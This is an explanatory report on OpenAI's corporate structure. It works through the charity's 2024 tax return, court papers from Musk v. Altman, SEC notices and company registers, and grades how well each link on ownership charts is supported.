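The charity left the columns for its share of income, share of year-end assets and percentage ownership empty for all three partnerships and all nine corporations. The chart therefore shows 13 links without any of these figures.

The only account of the charity's economic interest is a short note in Part VII, at the end of the schedule. In it, OpenAI explains that its for-profit subsidiaries have a capped-profit structure, which limits what investors and employees can receive. The charity has a "small investment interest" in the capped-profit entities, received in exchange for the assets it originally contributed. It also has a right to all profits distributed above the cap. Its share of income or loss for 2024 was zero.

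An example with invented numbers shows why the charity might leave the percentage blank. Suppose investors put in $1 billion and can take out at most ten times that amount, leaving aside the charity's small direct stake. If the business distributes $8 billion, the investors get all of it. If it distributes $15 billion, they get $10 billion and the charity gets $5 billion, or a third. If it distributes $100 billion, the charity gets $90 billion, or 90%. Because the charity's share depends on the total distributed, no single percentage describes it, and the note doesn't give the real cap or the size of the direct stake. The blank column doesn't mean zero, though, because the note confirms that the charity owned something.

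The charity answered "No" for all three partnerships in the column for disproportionate allocations, meaning profit shares that don't match capital. A cap on investors' profits would seem to call for a "Yes". Perhaps the cap had not yet affected how the companies divided a year's income, but the charity doesn't explain its answer.

The charity also answered "No" when asked if it had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13), which roughly means one that it majority-owns. This answer is the closest the return comes to putting a limit on the charity's stake, but it needs careful reading, because a preparer has to decide how to count a right to everything above a cap. It is also odd given the nine corporations in Part IV, since corporations are usually listed there because the charity has more than half of their stock, by votes or by value. The two entries fit together best if the charity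 controlled these companies through entities that it managed but mostly did not own. That explanation is consistent with the "Yes" in the managing-partner column, and it makes the return much better evidence of control than of ownership.

The balance sheet has no numbers for the business either. The charity reported total assets of $14,665,036 at the end of 2024, including about $14.1 million in cash, $233,142 in intangible assets, and $342,921 in other assets. All three lines for investments are zero. Yet the Associated Press reported that investors had valued the business at $157 billion by October 2024, and according to Wikipedia, a share sale in October 2025 valued it at $500 billion.

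The note in Part VII describes a claim the charity had on the business, so the zeros don't mean it had none. An interest received early in exchange for assets with little book value can stay on an organization's books at almost nothing, however valuable it becomes. The small figure for intangible assets also doesn't show who owned OpenAI's models and patents. Under US accounting rules, an organization mostly records its own research as an expense, so a valuable invention can be missing from its balance sheet.

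### The board and its members

The charity had nine voting directors at the end of 2024, and it reported eight of them as independent. Altman was the exception.

On lines 6 and 7 of Part VI, the charity checked "Yes" to indicate that it had members, that they could elect directors, and that certain decisions needed their approval. OpenAI explains on Schedule O that the members are the people serving as directors at the time. The directors, acting as members, therefore elect the directors and approve changes to the governing documents and "certain material transactions". Someone who looked only at the checkboxes would conclude that another party stood above the board.

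The chain of control therefore ended at the board, and no investor had a right to appoint a director of the charity. Altman swore to this under penalties of perjury. But this disclosure covers only the charity itself, so if an investor could veto a decision at OpenAI Global, the charity didn't have to report it here.

In 2024 the eight independent directors received $971,226 in all from related organizations below the charity in the corporate structure, and nothing from the charity itself. Their pay ranged from $53,494 for Zico Kolter to $143,702 for Lawrence Summers, and each worked an average of five hours a week. They still counted as independent under the IRS test despite this pay.

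So the independent directors were paid by companies they were supposed to oversee. Directors of ordinary companies also receive fees from the company they supervise, and a charity that controls a subsidiary can decide what the subsidiary pays. The return doesn't say which company paid the directors or who set their fees. Knowing this would help us judge whether management could use the fees as leverage over the board.

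The charity reported one employee for the year, and the only person it reported paying was Chris Clark, its treasurer and secretary. He worked about ten hours a week for the charity, which paid him $12,933, and 30 for related organizations, which paid him $166,484. Altman worked five hours a week for the charity and 35 for related organizations, the same split as the president in the earlier example. A board with so few staff must get most of its information about the business from people who work for the business. It still has the legal power to dismiss them, as it did with Altman in November 2023.

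### Stakes in the business

On Schedule J, OpenAI reported that three of the people listed in Part VII took part in an equity-based pay arrangement in 2024. They held profits interests issued by a related organization. A profits interest is a right to share in a partnership's future profits and growth. The holder would get nothing if the partnership sold everything and closed on the day the interest was granted, but the interest can become very valuable if the partnership grows.

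The form asks the charity to name the people in such arrangements and give the amounts. OpenAI's explanation includes no names or amounts. Part VII lists 12 people, including former directors, so it isn't clear whether any of the three was on the board at the time.

The return supports the conclusion that some of the charity's present or former insiders stood to gain from growth in the business, but it doesn't show which ones, or whether Altman was among them. Schedule J's pay table has three names for 2024 (Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever), but they aren't necessarily the three holders of profits interests. People are in that table because of how much they earned or because they are former insiders. OpenAI also reported three holders for 2023, when the pay table had only two names, so the two lists can't be the same for that year, and there is no reason to assume that they are for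 2024.

### Checks on the return itself

According to OpenAI, the charity had no audited statements for 2024, only statements that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed, which is a lighter check. The year before, OpenAI had answered "Yes" when asked if the charity was included in audited statements for a larger group. The 2024 return doesn't explain the change. A preparer may have ticked the wrong box in one of the two years, or the auditors may have left the charity out of the group's accounts. OpenAI's business may still have been audited, because the question is about the charity.

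The charity's answer on line 16b of Part VI contradicts its explanation on Schedule O. It answered "Yes" when asked if it followed a written policy for evaluating joint ventures and protecting its exempt status in them. On Schedule O, it stated that it "does not have a written joint venture policy" with its for-profit subsidiaries. It then listed what it did instead, including keeping control of the subsidiaries and requiring their governing documents to put the charitable purpose ahead of maximizing profit.

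If those terms exist, they are probably the most important fact about control in the return, but the public can't read them there. The charity answered that it makes no documents public "except as required by law" when asked how it makes its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available. In the return for 2022, OpenAI had written that documents were available on request, but it changed that answer in the return for 2023. The law still requires the charity to show its annual returns and its 2016 application, so an outsider can get the original founding documents, but not necessarily later amendments.

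The charity reported a significant change to its governing documents, which Schedule O describes in one sentence as OpenAI Inc. becoming OpenAI Foundation on October 28, 2025. This appears in a return for 2024 because the question covers changes since the charity filed its previous return. The recapitalization took place on the same day, but Schedule O has no further details about it. Checking whether the charity changed other terms that day requires the governing documents themselves.

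### Entities that appear and vanish

OpenAI tends to file close to the last possible day. It filed its return for 2018 on November 15, 2019, according to the data aggregator Siviq's page *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R for 2021, was submitted on November 15, 2022. Altman signed the return for 2023 on November 13, 2024.

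The schedules for 2022 to 2024 show how much the group changed. Each cell below gives the direct controlling entity for that year.

| Entity | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GP LLC | The charity | The charity | The charity |
| OpenAI L.P. | OpenAI GP LLC | Not listed | Not listed |
| Aestas (L.P. in 2022, then LLC) | OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI LLC | OpenAI L.P. | OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI GP LLC |
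| OpenAI Holdings LLC | Not listed | OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI Global LLC | Not listed | OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OAI Corporation | Not listed | OpenAI Holdings LLC | OpenAI Holdings LLC |
| Seven companies under OpenAI LLC | Not listed | Not listed | OpenAI LLC |

Employer identification numbers (EINs) help match the rows. Aestas L.P. and Aestas LLC have the same EIN, so they are almost certainly one entity that changed its legal form. OpenAI L.P.'s EIN isn't on the 2023 or 2024 schedules, and OpenAI Global has a new one.

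OpenAI Global appears to have taken over the partnership's role. In 2022, OpenAI reported leasing facilities or equipment worth $3,752,097 to OpenAI L.P. and receiving $4,113,078 from it as reimbursement for expenses. The next year, OpenAI reported the same kinds of transactions with OpenAI Global, for smaller amounts. The old partnership might be the unnamed single-member LLC, if it converted to an LLC with one owner. That is a guess, which could be checked against court papers.

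OpenAI LLC's listed direct controller similarly changed, from OpenAI L.P. in 2022 to OpenAI GP LLC from 2023. OpenAI may have moved the company out from under the partnership in which outside investors held their interests. Or the structure may have stayed the same, and the preparer began to name the manager at the top of the group instead of the company in between. The difference matters because seven more companies sit below OpenAI LLC in the 2024 chart.

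The recorded domiciles also changed. The return for 2022 lists OpenAI L.P., Aestas L.P. and OpenAI LLC as Delaware entities. The next two returns list Aestas LLC, OpenAI LLC and the new entities as Californian. The companies may have moved their legal homes, or the preparer may have entered the state of the office address in the domicile column. State registers can show which happened.

The seven companies that first appear in 2024 include subsidiaries in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which is consistent with OpenAI expanding abroad. But the charity may have left some of the seven off the previous schedule, so OpenAI didn't necessarily form them all in 2024.

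### The board in November 2023

The same three returns show that the board turned over almost completely. OpenAI reported nine directors at the end of 2022, six of them independent, and three directors at the end of 2023. A note on Schedule O of the 2023 return explains the drop.

According to OpenAI's note, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board between February and May 2023, reducing it to six. Altman and Brockman stopped being directors on November 19 (news reports at the time put Altman's dismissal two days earlier). Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left on November 29, when Bret Taylor and Summers joined. Of the nine directors from 2022, only Adam D'Angelo remained.

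After three directors left in the spring, the board had six members, so four votes made a majority. The four directors other than Altman and Brockman could together remove the head of a company worth many billions of dollars without asking its investors. Because the board elected its own members, they could also choose their own replacements.

None of this was in a public return in November 2023, when it would have been most useful. The newest return anyone could have read then was the one for 2022, which the charity had an extension to file by November 15, 2023. It listed the old nine-member board and OpenAI L.P. but did not mention OpenAI Global or OpenAI Holdings. The return with the dates of the directors' departures came a year later.

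A smaller change was in pay. In 2022, related organizations paid Zilis and Hurd $75,000 each, while Hoffman, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner received nothing. By 2024, every independent director received a fee from the business. The charity had no whistleblower policy in 2022 but wrote that it would adopt one as part of a wider governance update, and it reported having one in 2024.

### Spending after 2019

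The charity's expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million in 2019, more sharply than its income. Siviq gives a net margin of −3.2% for 2018, which implies revenue of about $49 million. OpenAI reported gross receipts of $31.9 million for 2019 and $3.5 million for 2020.

By 2021 the charity was close to dormant financially, spending $1.39 million and taking in $11,728. In 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had total revenue of $44,485 and expenses of $1.29 million. The revenue figure excludes the millions of dollars that OpenAI L.P. paid the charity that year, probably because the charity treated them as repayment of costs it had covered for the partnership.

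Spending then rose to $2.87 million in 2023 and $7.78 million in 2024. Nearly 98% of the 2024 figure was grants, many of them to universities for research on controlling very capable AI systems. The charity's activity did increase, but its spending doesn't measure its power over the business. That power came from OpenAI GP LLC, and it was the same when the charity spent $1.29 million in a year as in 2024, when it spent six times as much.

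To remain a public charity under the test it uses, OpenAI's nonprofit must normally get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. If it became a private foundation instead, it would stop filing Schedule R. It reported 86.75% public support for 2024, so it was in no immediate danger of that. But it received only $4,433 in contributions that year, against $686,838 in investment income, and about two thirds of its contributions over the five years came in 2023.

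### The word "safely"

In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, the mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim was right that OpenAI had removed "safely". It had also removed the clause about financial return, which arguably has more to do with control because it concerned the charity's relationship to its investors.

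The word "safely" still appears a page later, where OpenAI describes its programs and writes of "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity". In the same passage, OpenAI reports that the charity set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, which Kolter chaired at the time of filing. The new mission line resembles the wording of OpenAI's 2018 charter, so OpenAI didn't invent it for this return.

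The change to the mission statement was evidently deliberate. The return does contain what look like editing slips, as somebody seems to have replaced the old name with the new one throughout the text. In 2023, OpenAI called the charity "the governing body for all of OpenAI". In 2024 it became the governing body "for all of OpenAI Foundation", which makes the charity its own governing body. "OpenAI Scholars" likewise became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars". But replacing a name can't turn two long sentences into one short one, and the new version appears in both places on the form for a mission statement.

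The legal effect of the choice is less clear. The mission line on a Form 990 is a brief description that the charity writes each year. The directors' legal duties depend on the purposes in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and a charity can shorten its mission line without amending that certificate. The old wording was an unusually direct public statement that OpenAI did not need to make money for anyone, and the charity dropped it in the first return it signed after its business became a public benefit corporation with shareholders.

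## Checking the tax return against court papers, securities notices and company registers

OpenAI's tax return for 2024 doesn't name the company that OpenAI Global LLC owned outright, or explain why OpenAI LLC had a different direct controller from 2023 on. It also gives California as the legal home of companies that an earlier return had placed in Delaware. Other public records, especially the papers from one lawsuit, clear up most of these points.

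*OpenAI corporate structure*, a chart on the free media library Wikimedia Commons, is a good guide to these records. Its volunteer author, Domdomegg, last revised it on November 6, 2025. The notes under the chart cite a source for nearly every link. Where no record names a company's parent, Domdomegg usually says that the link is an inference. Readers who disagree with the chart can still use the notes to find sources.

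### The papers in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, OpenAI and many of its affiliates in federal court in August 2024 (case number 4:24-cv-04722). The case went to trial in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that Musk answered OpenAI's counterclaims that August. The public filings are on PACER, the courts' paid system, and the free archive CourtListener has copies of many of them.

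The most useful court paper for charting a company's ownership is the corporate disclosure statement. A company in a federal lawsuit must name its parent corporation and any publicly held corporation that owns 10% or more of its stock, so that judges can check whether they have a financial conflict. It must file an update when the facts change. OpenAI filed one on November 5, 2025, as document 349, eight days after its recapitalization.

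Domdomegg quotes what the statement says about each company's parent. OpenAI LLC is a subsidiary of OpenAI OpCo LLC, which the tax return never names. OpCo is a subsidiary of OpenAI Global LLC, which is a subsidiary of both OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global HoldCo Inc., a company new to the structure. OAI Corporation is a subsidiary of OpenAI Holdings LLC, which is a subsidiary of OpenAI Group PBC, the business's new top company.

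The statement's purpose limits what it discloses. It covers only companies that are parties to the case, so OpenAI's foreign subsidiaries are missing. It identifies subsidiaries without giving the percentage owned. It lists Microsoft as having a financial interest of 10% or more in OpenAI Global, which could mean 10% or 49%. A private investment fund with 15% would not have to be listed, because the rule requires disclosure only of publicly held corporations.

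A complaint is much weaker evidence because it contains one side's allegations, and Musk made many of his "on information and belief". But the defendant has to admit each allegation, deny it or plead a lack of knowledge, as OpenAI (2025) did paragraph by paragraph when it answered the amended complaint that April. An admission generally binds the company for the rest of the case, so it is strong evidence even though nobody swore to it.

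Denials need more careful reading because they can be narrow. Musk alleged that OpenAI Global was the only member of OpenAI LLC. OpenAI denied this, but elsewhere in its answer to the complaint it admitted that OpenAI Global was an "indirect owner" of OpenAI LLC. This meant that OpenAI Global held its stake through another company.

Musk alleged that OpenAI OpCo began in September 2018 as OpenAI L.P. and became an LLC in January 2023. OpenAI denied this, although it had written nearly the same thing in its counterclaims, in the same document. Its lawyers may have objected to the name, since the partnership was originally called SummerSafe L.P. A party can flatly deny a long sentence because of a few words in it, so the denial isn't evidence that the opposite is true.

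The unnamed single-member LLC in the tax return is probably OpenAI OpCo, the company that OpenAI L.P. was converted into. OpCo had been an LLC since January 2023, OpenAI Global owned it, and it appears nowhere else on Schedule R. It is probably also the main operating company. OpenAI admitted that Altman returned in November 2023 as chief executive of both the charity and OpCo, and Greg Brockman as OpCo's president. If both inferences are right, Schedule R omits the name of the main operating company.

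### Owners and managers side by side

Unlike Schedule R, the court papers often distinguish a company's owner from its manager. In the table below, the owners of the two Aestas companies and of OpenAI LLC come from Domdomegg's notes, and everything else comes from OpenAI's admissions of April 2025. All the companies in the table are Delaware entities.

| Company | Formed | Owners | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
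| Aestas Management Company LLC | February 10, 2023 | Employees and former employees | OpenAI GP LLC |
| Aestas LLC | September 19, 2018 | Aestas Management Company | Not stated |
| OpenAI Holdings LLC | March 17, 2023 | Aestas LLC and various individuals | Not stated |
| OAI Corporation | Became a corporation on September 5, 2023 | OpenAI Holdings | Not stated |
| OpenAI Global LLC | December 28, 2022 | OAI Corporation and Microsoft | OpenAI GP LLC |
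| OpenAI OpCo LLC | September 19, 2018 | OpenAI Global | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI LLC | September 17, 2020 | OpenAI OpCo | Not stated |

The employees' claim on profits reached OpCo through five companies (both Aestas companies, OpenAI Holdings, OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global), while the charity's control reached it through one, OpenAI GP. The court papers also confirm that OpenAI Holdings owned part of OpenAI Global, through OAI Corporation, which Schedule R does not show.

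### What Form D adds

Form D, the notice of a private securities sale, is due within 15 days of the first sale. Anyone can search for these notices by company name or filer number in EDGAR, the free database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If an LLC has no officers in the ordinary sense, the form's entry for executives can reveal its manager.

According to the disclosure statement, Aestas Management Company, the vehicle for employees' equity, has no parent corporation. That may well be accurate, since employees hold the units, but a chart based on the statement alone would show an independent company. The company's Form D notice shows that OpenAI GP LLC runs it, as executive officer, director and promoter, and OpenAI later admitted in court that OpenAI GP is the manager.

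A researcher who matches companies by name could easily confuse Aestas Management Company with OpenAI Holdings LLC. In an email to former employees that someone posted on X, OpenAI wrote that Aestas used to be "OpenAI Holdings, LP". OpenAI Holdings LLC is a different company, which OpenAI formed five weeks after Aestas's official formation date. Matching by tax number, SEC filer number or state file number is safer.

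Each Form D describes only one offering, and the SEC doesn't verify it before publication.

### Registers at home and abroad

Delaware's free name search gives an entity's exact name, file number, formation date and registered agent. A copy of the certificate costs extra. The search can prove that a company exists, but it doesn't show who owns or manages an LLC.

For example, Domdomegg found "OpenAI Infra Holdings" in the register, guessed from the name that it had to do with data centers, and drew its links as unconfirmed. This caution was sensible because a familiar name does not prove a connection. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, Musk had his wealth manager register a Delaware company called "Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc." in September 2017, while he was seeking control of a planned for-profit. Someone searching the register today might well mistake it for part of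 OpenAI's group.

Musk's original complaint leaves a similar question unresolved. HackerNoon's *Elon Musk's Lawsuit Unveils OpenAI’s Complex Corporate Network* (2024) lists OpenAI Investment LLC, formed in Delaware on February 6, 2023, among the parties. Neither the amended complaint's list of parties nor the charity's Schedule R for 2024 includes it. Delaware's company register can confirm the date, but other sources would be needed to establish who owns the company and why Musk dropped it.

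Foreign registers often reveal more than Delaware's. The United Kingdom's Companies House gives free access to a company's incorporation papers, which name its first shareholders, and to its accounts, which often name its parent. The UK also has a register of "persons with significant control", but a private US parent may be missing from it because only certain kinds of company can be listed. Ireland's Companies Registration Office sells copies of annual returns, which list shareholders, for a few euros. India's Ministry of Corporate Affairs publishes basic company data for free but charges for the underlying filings.

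OpenAI Ireland Limited first appears on the schedule in the charity's 2024 tax return, but it dates from March 24, 2023, according to the Irish registration details in Domdomegg's notes. Either the charity left it off the 2023 schedule by mistake, or OpenAI treated it as a disregarded part of its parent that year.

OpenAI's rules for suppliers tell vendors which legal entity to bill, so they name companies that press releases are unlikely to mention. Domdomegg found OpenAI France and OAI Singapore there, along with Radix Holdings LLC, which accepts bills only for leases and rent, and Summerlight Technologies, which accepts them for the Canadian entity. The rules are good evidence that OpenAI uses these companies, but they don't show who owns them.

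Domdomegg's chart placed eight regional or specialist companies under OpenAI LLC by inference. Altman signed the return for 2024 eleven days after the chart was last revised, and the return's Schedule R confirmed five of those placements (the companies in the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Singapore and Canada). The schedule doesn't list the other three, which are Radix Holdings, an Indian company and "OAI Ireland Limited". Radix may be a disregarded LLC. The Indian company may have been formed after 2024, which could be checked in the Indian register.

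OAI Ireland is harder to identify. Domdomegg treats it as a separate company from OpenAI Ireland Limited, yet treats "OAI Japan" and "OpenAI Japan" as one company. Either choice could be right, but the only way to tell whether two similar names belong to the same company is to compare registration numbers.

### When the records disagree

Two records can conflict because they describe different dates, because they use "control" or "parent" in different senses, or because somebody made a mistake. It makes sense to check the dates first, since that is easiest.

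Differing dates can explain some conflicts between records. The return for 2024 puts OpenAI GP LLC directly under the charity, while the disclosure statement makes it a subsidiary of OpenAI Group PBC. Both records can be correct, because OpenAI recapitalized between the two dates, on October 28, 2025. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, announced the recapitalization in *Built to benefit everyone* as "simplifying its corporate structure" (Taylor, 2025). The conflicts over OpenAI LLC, Aestas LLC and the domiciles take more work to resolve.

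### OpenAI LLC: OpenAI GP or OpenAI OpCo

The return puts OpenAI LLC directly under OpenAI GP LLC, but the disclosure statement puts it under OpenAI OpCo. The recapitalization probably doesn't explain this difference, because OpenAI had already called OpenAI Global an indirect owner of OpenAI LLC in April 2025, six months before the recapitalization.

In its tax return for 2022, the charity named OpenAI L.P. as OpenAI LLC's direct controller. OpenAI L.P. later became OpenAI OpCo, so OpenAI LLC has the same parent in that return as in the 2025 court paper. OpenAI probably never moved OpenAI LLC to another parent. The entry changed in 2023, probably because the preparer started to name the manager instead of the owner.

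The rest of the 2024 schedule fits that explanation. All four LLCs in Parts III and IV have OpenAI GP as their direct controller. The eight corporations have the company that appears to hold their shares, such as OpenAI Holdings for OAI Corporation. A preparer who asked "who runs this?" for an LLC and "who owns the shares?" for a corporation would produce exactly these entries. (The test is partly circular, because for most of the foreign companies Schedule R is itself the best evidence of who holds the shares.)

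The entry may still be wrong. The form asks for the direct controller, so if OpenAI GP ran OpenAI LLC only by running OpCo, the preparer skipped a level. If OpenAI LLC's own operating agreement names OpenAI GP as manager, the entry is right. The agreement is private, so I would treat this as a difference in meaning that may also contain an error. On a chart for 2024, I would draw two lines to OpenAI LLC, one from OpCo labeled "owns" and one from OpenAI GP labeled "manages".

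*OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* obtained the charity's newest tax filing. If Schedule R of that filing names OpenAI GP again, a change of date becomes an even less likely explanation.

### Aestas LLC: OpenAI GP or Aestas Management Company

The return also lists Aestas LLC under OpenAI GP, while the disclosure statement lists it as a subsidiary of Aestas Management Company. The statement is the later document, but Aestas Management Company had existed since February 2023, so the structure need not have changed in 2025. As with OpenAI LLC, the difference between owning and managing explains most of the conflict. OpenAI GP manages Aestas Management Company, which owns Aestas LLC.

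The charity listed Aestas LLC among companies taxed as partnerships, and a partnership needs at least two owners, so Aestas Management Company was probably not the only member in 2024. OpenAI GP may have been the other member, with a tiny stake and the power to manage, which would make both records literally correct.

But this doesn't explain why Aestas Management Company is missing from Schedule R. If it was taxed as a partnership and OpenAI GP was its managing member, the IRS test required the charity to list it. OpenAI GP may instead manage the company without being a member, which might put the company outside the test, or the preparer may have overlooked it. The public records don't show which explanation is right. The omission matters because employees held their stakes through this company.

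Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unvetted summary of the case, cites a pretrial statement (document 427) for the claim that Aestas LLC became a direct member of OpenAI Global on January 23, 2023, with a "target redemption amount" of $150 billion. OpenAI's answer lists only two members of OpenAI Global, Microsoft and OAI Corporation. Both accounts could be correct for different dates, because OpenAI did not form OpenAI Holdings, which now stands between Aestas and OAI Corporation, until March 2023. The $150 billion would be one of the few public figures bearing on the profit caps, so it is worth checking in document 427 before citing it.

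### "CA" and Delaware

The return gives "CA" as the legal domicile of OpenAI Holdings. Musk's complaint describes it as a Delaware company, and OpenAI admitted this. The same conflict exists for OpenAI GP, OpenAI Global, Aestas LLC, OpenAI LLC and OAI Corporation.

OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that OpenAI Holdings was registered in California as an out-of-state company. For the charity's listing to be correct as well, the company would have had to move its legal home to California by the end of 2023, when the charity first listed it there, and out again within 16 months. The listing can't be explained by a different meaning of "legal domicile", because the IRS defines the term as the place whose law governs the entity. The California entry is almost certainly an error, probably because the preparer entered the state of the San Francisco office.

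For Summerlight Technologies the same code is correct. OpenAI's billing rules confirm that the company is Canadian, as its Toronto address suggested.

The mistake has little practical effect. Someone who orders OpenAI Holdings' founding certificate from California will find only its registration as an out-of-state company and will have to try Delaware. But the error appears six times in a return that an officer signed under penalties of perjury, and it was in the previous year's return too, so nobody seems to have checked that column closely.

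### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The Startup Fund is missing from the charity's Schedule R for a different reason. Its legal owner was Sam Altman, not OpenAI or the charity. The fund invests in young AI companies, and Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) describes OpenAI as marketing it much like a corporate venture arm. According to Axios (2024), it launched in late 2021 and had $175 million in commitments by May 2023, with Microsoft among its outside limited partners.

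Reuters reported that Altman had raised the fund's money and made its investment decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to start quickly and that, given its structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". OpenAI has said he had no financial interest in the fund. If that is right, he controlled the fund with no economic interest in it, the reverse of an ordinary limited partner's position.

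The OpenAI Startup Fund isn't on Schedule R because the charity did not meet the IRS tests for controlling a partnership. Altman held the general partner's role, and OpenAI was not an investor, according to Inquirer Business' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*. Altman didn't control the charity alone, so the two had no common controller either.

An SEC filing dated March 29, 2024 showed that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021. Quartz noted that Altman was no longer listed as a general partner. OpenAI called the original arrangement temporary and said the change "provides further clarity".

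The reports don't name the form, but it was probably Form ADV, which investment advisers file. Unlike Form D, it lists an adviser's direct owners. It also lists a fund's gross assets, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* puts at more than $325 million, citing SEC filings. Advisers must update the form every year, so anyone studying a lab's venture fund should compare the current version with earlier ones.

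The court papers would not have revealed Altman's role. In the disclosure statement of November 2025, the general partner, OpenAI Startup Fund GP I LLC, reports that it has no parent corporation. The disclosure rule covers corporate owners but not individuals, so the statement would have been the same if Altman had owned the company instead of Hathaway.

Musk alleged that Altman controls the fund and stands to profit from it. OpenAI denied this in April 2025, a year after the transfer to Hathaway. The denial is therefore consistent with the SEC filing, but it does not establish who controlled the fund before 2024.

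The fund also has side vehicles, which are partnerships that collect money separately from the main fund. Musk's complaint names four, the first formed in December 2023, while Altman was still the owner. Domdomegg found a fifth and a sixth through their Form D notices, but had to assume that they have the same structure because they weren't parties to the lawsuit.

None of these records shows whether OpenAI can replace Hathaway. The general partner's private agreement could include that right, which would give OpenAI control of a fund it does not own. Domdomegg's chart draws the fund as a separate tree, with no line from the charity or the business. That is appropriate until a record of such a right turns up, but the chart should show Hathaway at the top and give March 29, 2024, as the date of the evidence.

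## Judging a finished chart: which links are stated, inferred or assumed

Most people learn who controls a company from a chart somebody else has made, rather than from court papers and tax schedules. On such a chart, a line based on a sworn filing can look exactly like one based on a hunch, and telling them apart requires checking the source of each link.

### The chart in The OpenAI Files

Two US nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a chart of OpenAI's structure on June 18, 2025, four months before the recapitalization. The chart is part of *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website about OpenAI's governance, leadership and safety record. Fortune (2025) describes both groups as tech watchdogs. The Midas Project started in early 2024, relies on public donations, and runs its campaigns mostly with unpaid volunteers.

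*The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*, Field's article for The Verge, reports that Tyler Johnston, executive director of the Midas Project, had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and had spent the last month on the report. The OpenAI Files site has more than 50 pages and includes diagrams of the original capped-profit structure, the proposed restructuring, and what Field calls the nonprofits' "best guess" at OpenAI's corporate structure. Its sources include corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and news reports. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), gives a total of more than 200 sources, but that covers the whole site, including former employees' accounts of safety work, so it is little help in judging how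 well any one line in the chart is supported.

A label like "best guess" is easily lost when others cite the work. When OpenAI completed its recapitalization, Perlo and Wu (2025) wrote for NBC News that it had simplified a "complex ownership web", and linked those words to the site's restructuring page. A reader could not tell from their sentence that the structure on that page was partly guesswork.

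The two groups state that they received no funding, editorial direction or other support from Elon Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI. This matters because Musk was suing OpenAI at the time. The statement is specific enough for someone to disprove, though it doesn't name the work's funders.

The authors also wanted a particular outcome. The Tech Oversight Project calls OpenAI an "unaccountable Big Tech giant" and urges action to keep the profit caps. Johnston, however, told Field that the report was an archival project and that readers could draw their own conclusions. The authors' views probably influenced which facts they presented, but those views matter much less for whether one company is a subsidiary of another, which anyone can check against a filing. OpenAI declined to comment to The Verge, so it neither confirmed nor corrected the chart.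 That August it had a process server deliver legal papers to Johnston's home, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

### Four grades of evidence

A link is stated if somebody in a position to know has named both entities and the relation between them in a filing. It is derived if establishing it requires combining two filings. It is assumed if no record gives the relation but similar companies in the group have it. It is guessed if only a name or a plausible purpose suggests it.

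Stated links can still be wrong, as when the charity entered the wrong state for six companies. It also matters who made the statement. Domdomegg's volunteer chart cites Musk's original complaint for the members of OpenAI Holdings LLC, but the complaint is only an allegation. The link counts as stated because OpenAI later admitted it in court. WPXI's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed the case, so the trial didn't settle whether his description of the company was accurate.

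The most important link for control in June 2025 was inferred from two records. In its return for 2023, the charity listed itself as the direct controller of OpenAI GP LLC. In April 2025, OpenAI admitted in court that OpenAI GP managed OpenAI OpCo LLC, which was probably the main operating company. Together, these records imply that the charity controlled OpCo, but only if OpenAI GP didn't change hands between the end of 2023 and April 2025. The charity's return for 2024, which came out in November 2025, closed most of this gap.

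One line in a chart can also contain several claims that need separate grades. On November 5, 2025, SoftBank and OpenAI announced a joint venture called SB OAI Japan. The press release names OpenAI Group PBC as a partner, so the connection is stated. In the notes to *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*, Domdomegg explains that the partners haven't disclosed their percentages, yet the chart's published code gives each 50%. The equal split is an assumption. It is a natural one for two partners, but they could just as well have agreed on 51% and 49%, which might give one of them control.

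### Eight links, graded

A chart of OpenAI in June 2025 needed the first three links below. The others come from Domdomegg's chart, as last revised on November 6, 2025.

| Link | Best evidence when the chart appeared | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Charity controls OpenAI GP LLC | The charity's return for 2023 | Stated |
| Charity controls OpenAI OpCo through OpenAI GP | The same return and OpenAI's court answer | Derived |
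| Charity will control the planned PBC | OpenAI's letter to California's attorney general | Stated as a plan, without the kind of control |
| OpenAI LLC owns OpenAI UK Ltd | The pattern of the group | Assumed |
| OpenAI LLC owns OpenAI Ireland Ltd | A lawsuit involving both companies | Assumed |
| OpenAI LLC owns Radix Holdings LLC | OpenAI's billing rules and the pattern of the group | Assumed |
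| OpenAI Group PBC owns 50% of SB OAI Japan | A press release without percentages | Connection stated, 50% assumed |
| OpenAI Infra Holdings owns 40% of Stargate LLC | A name in the Delaware register and news reports | Guessed |

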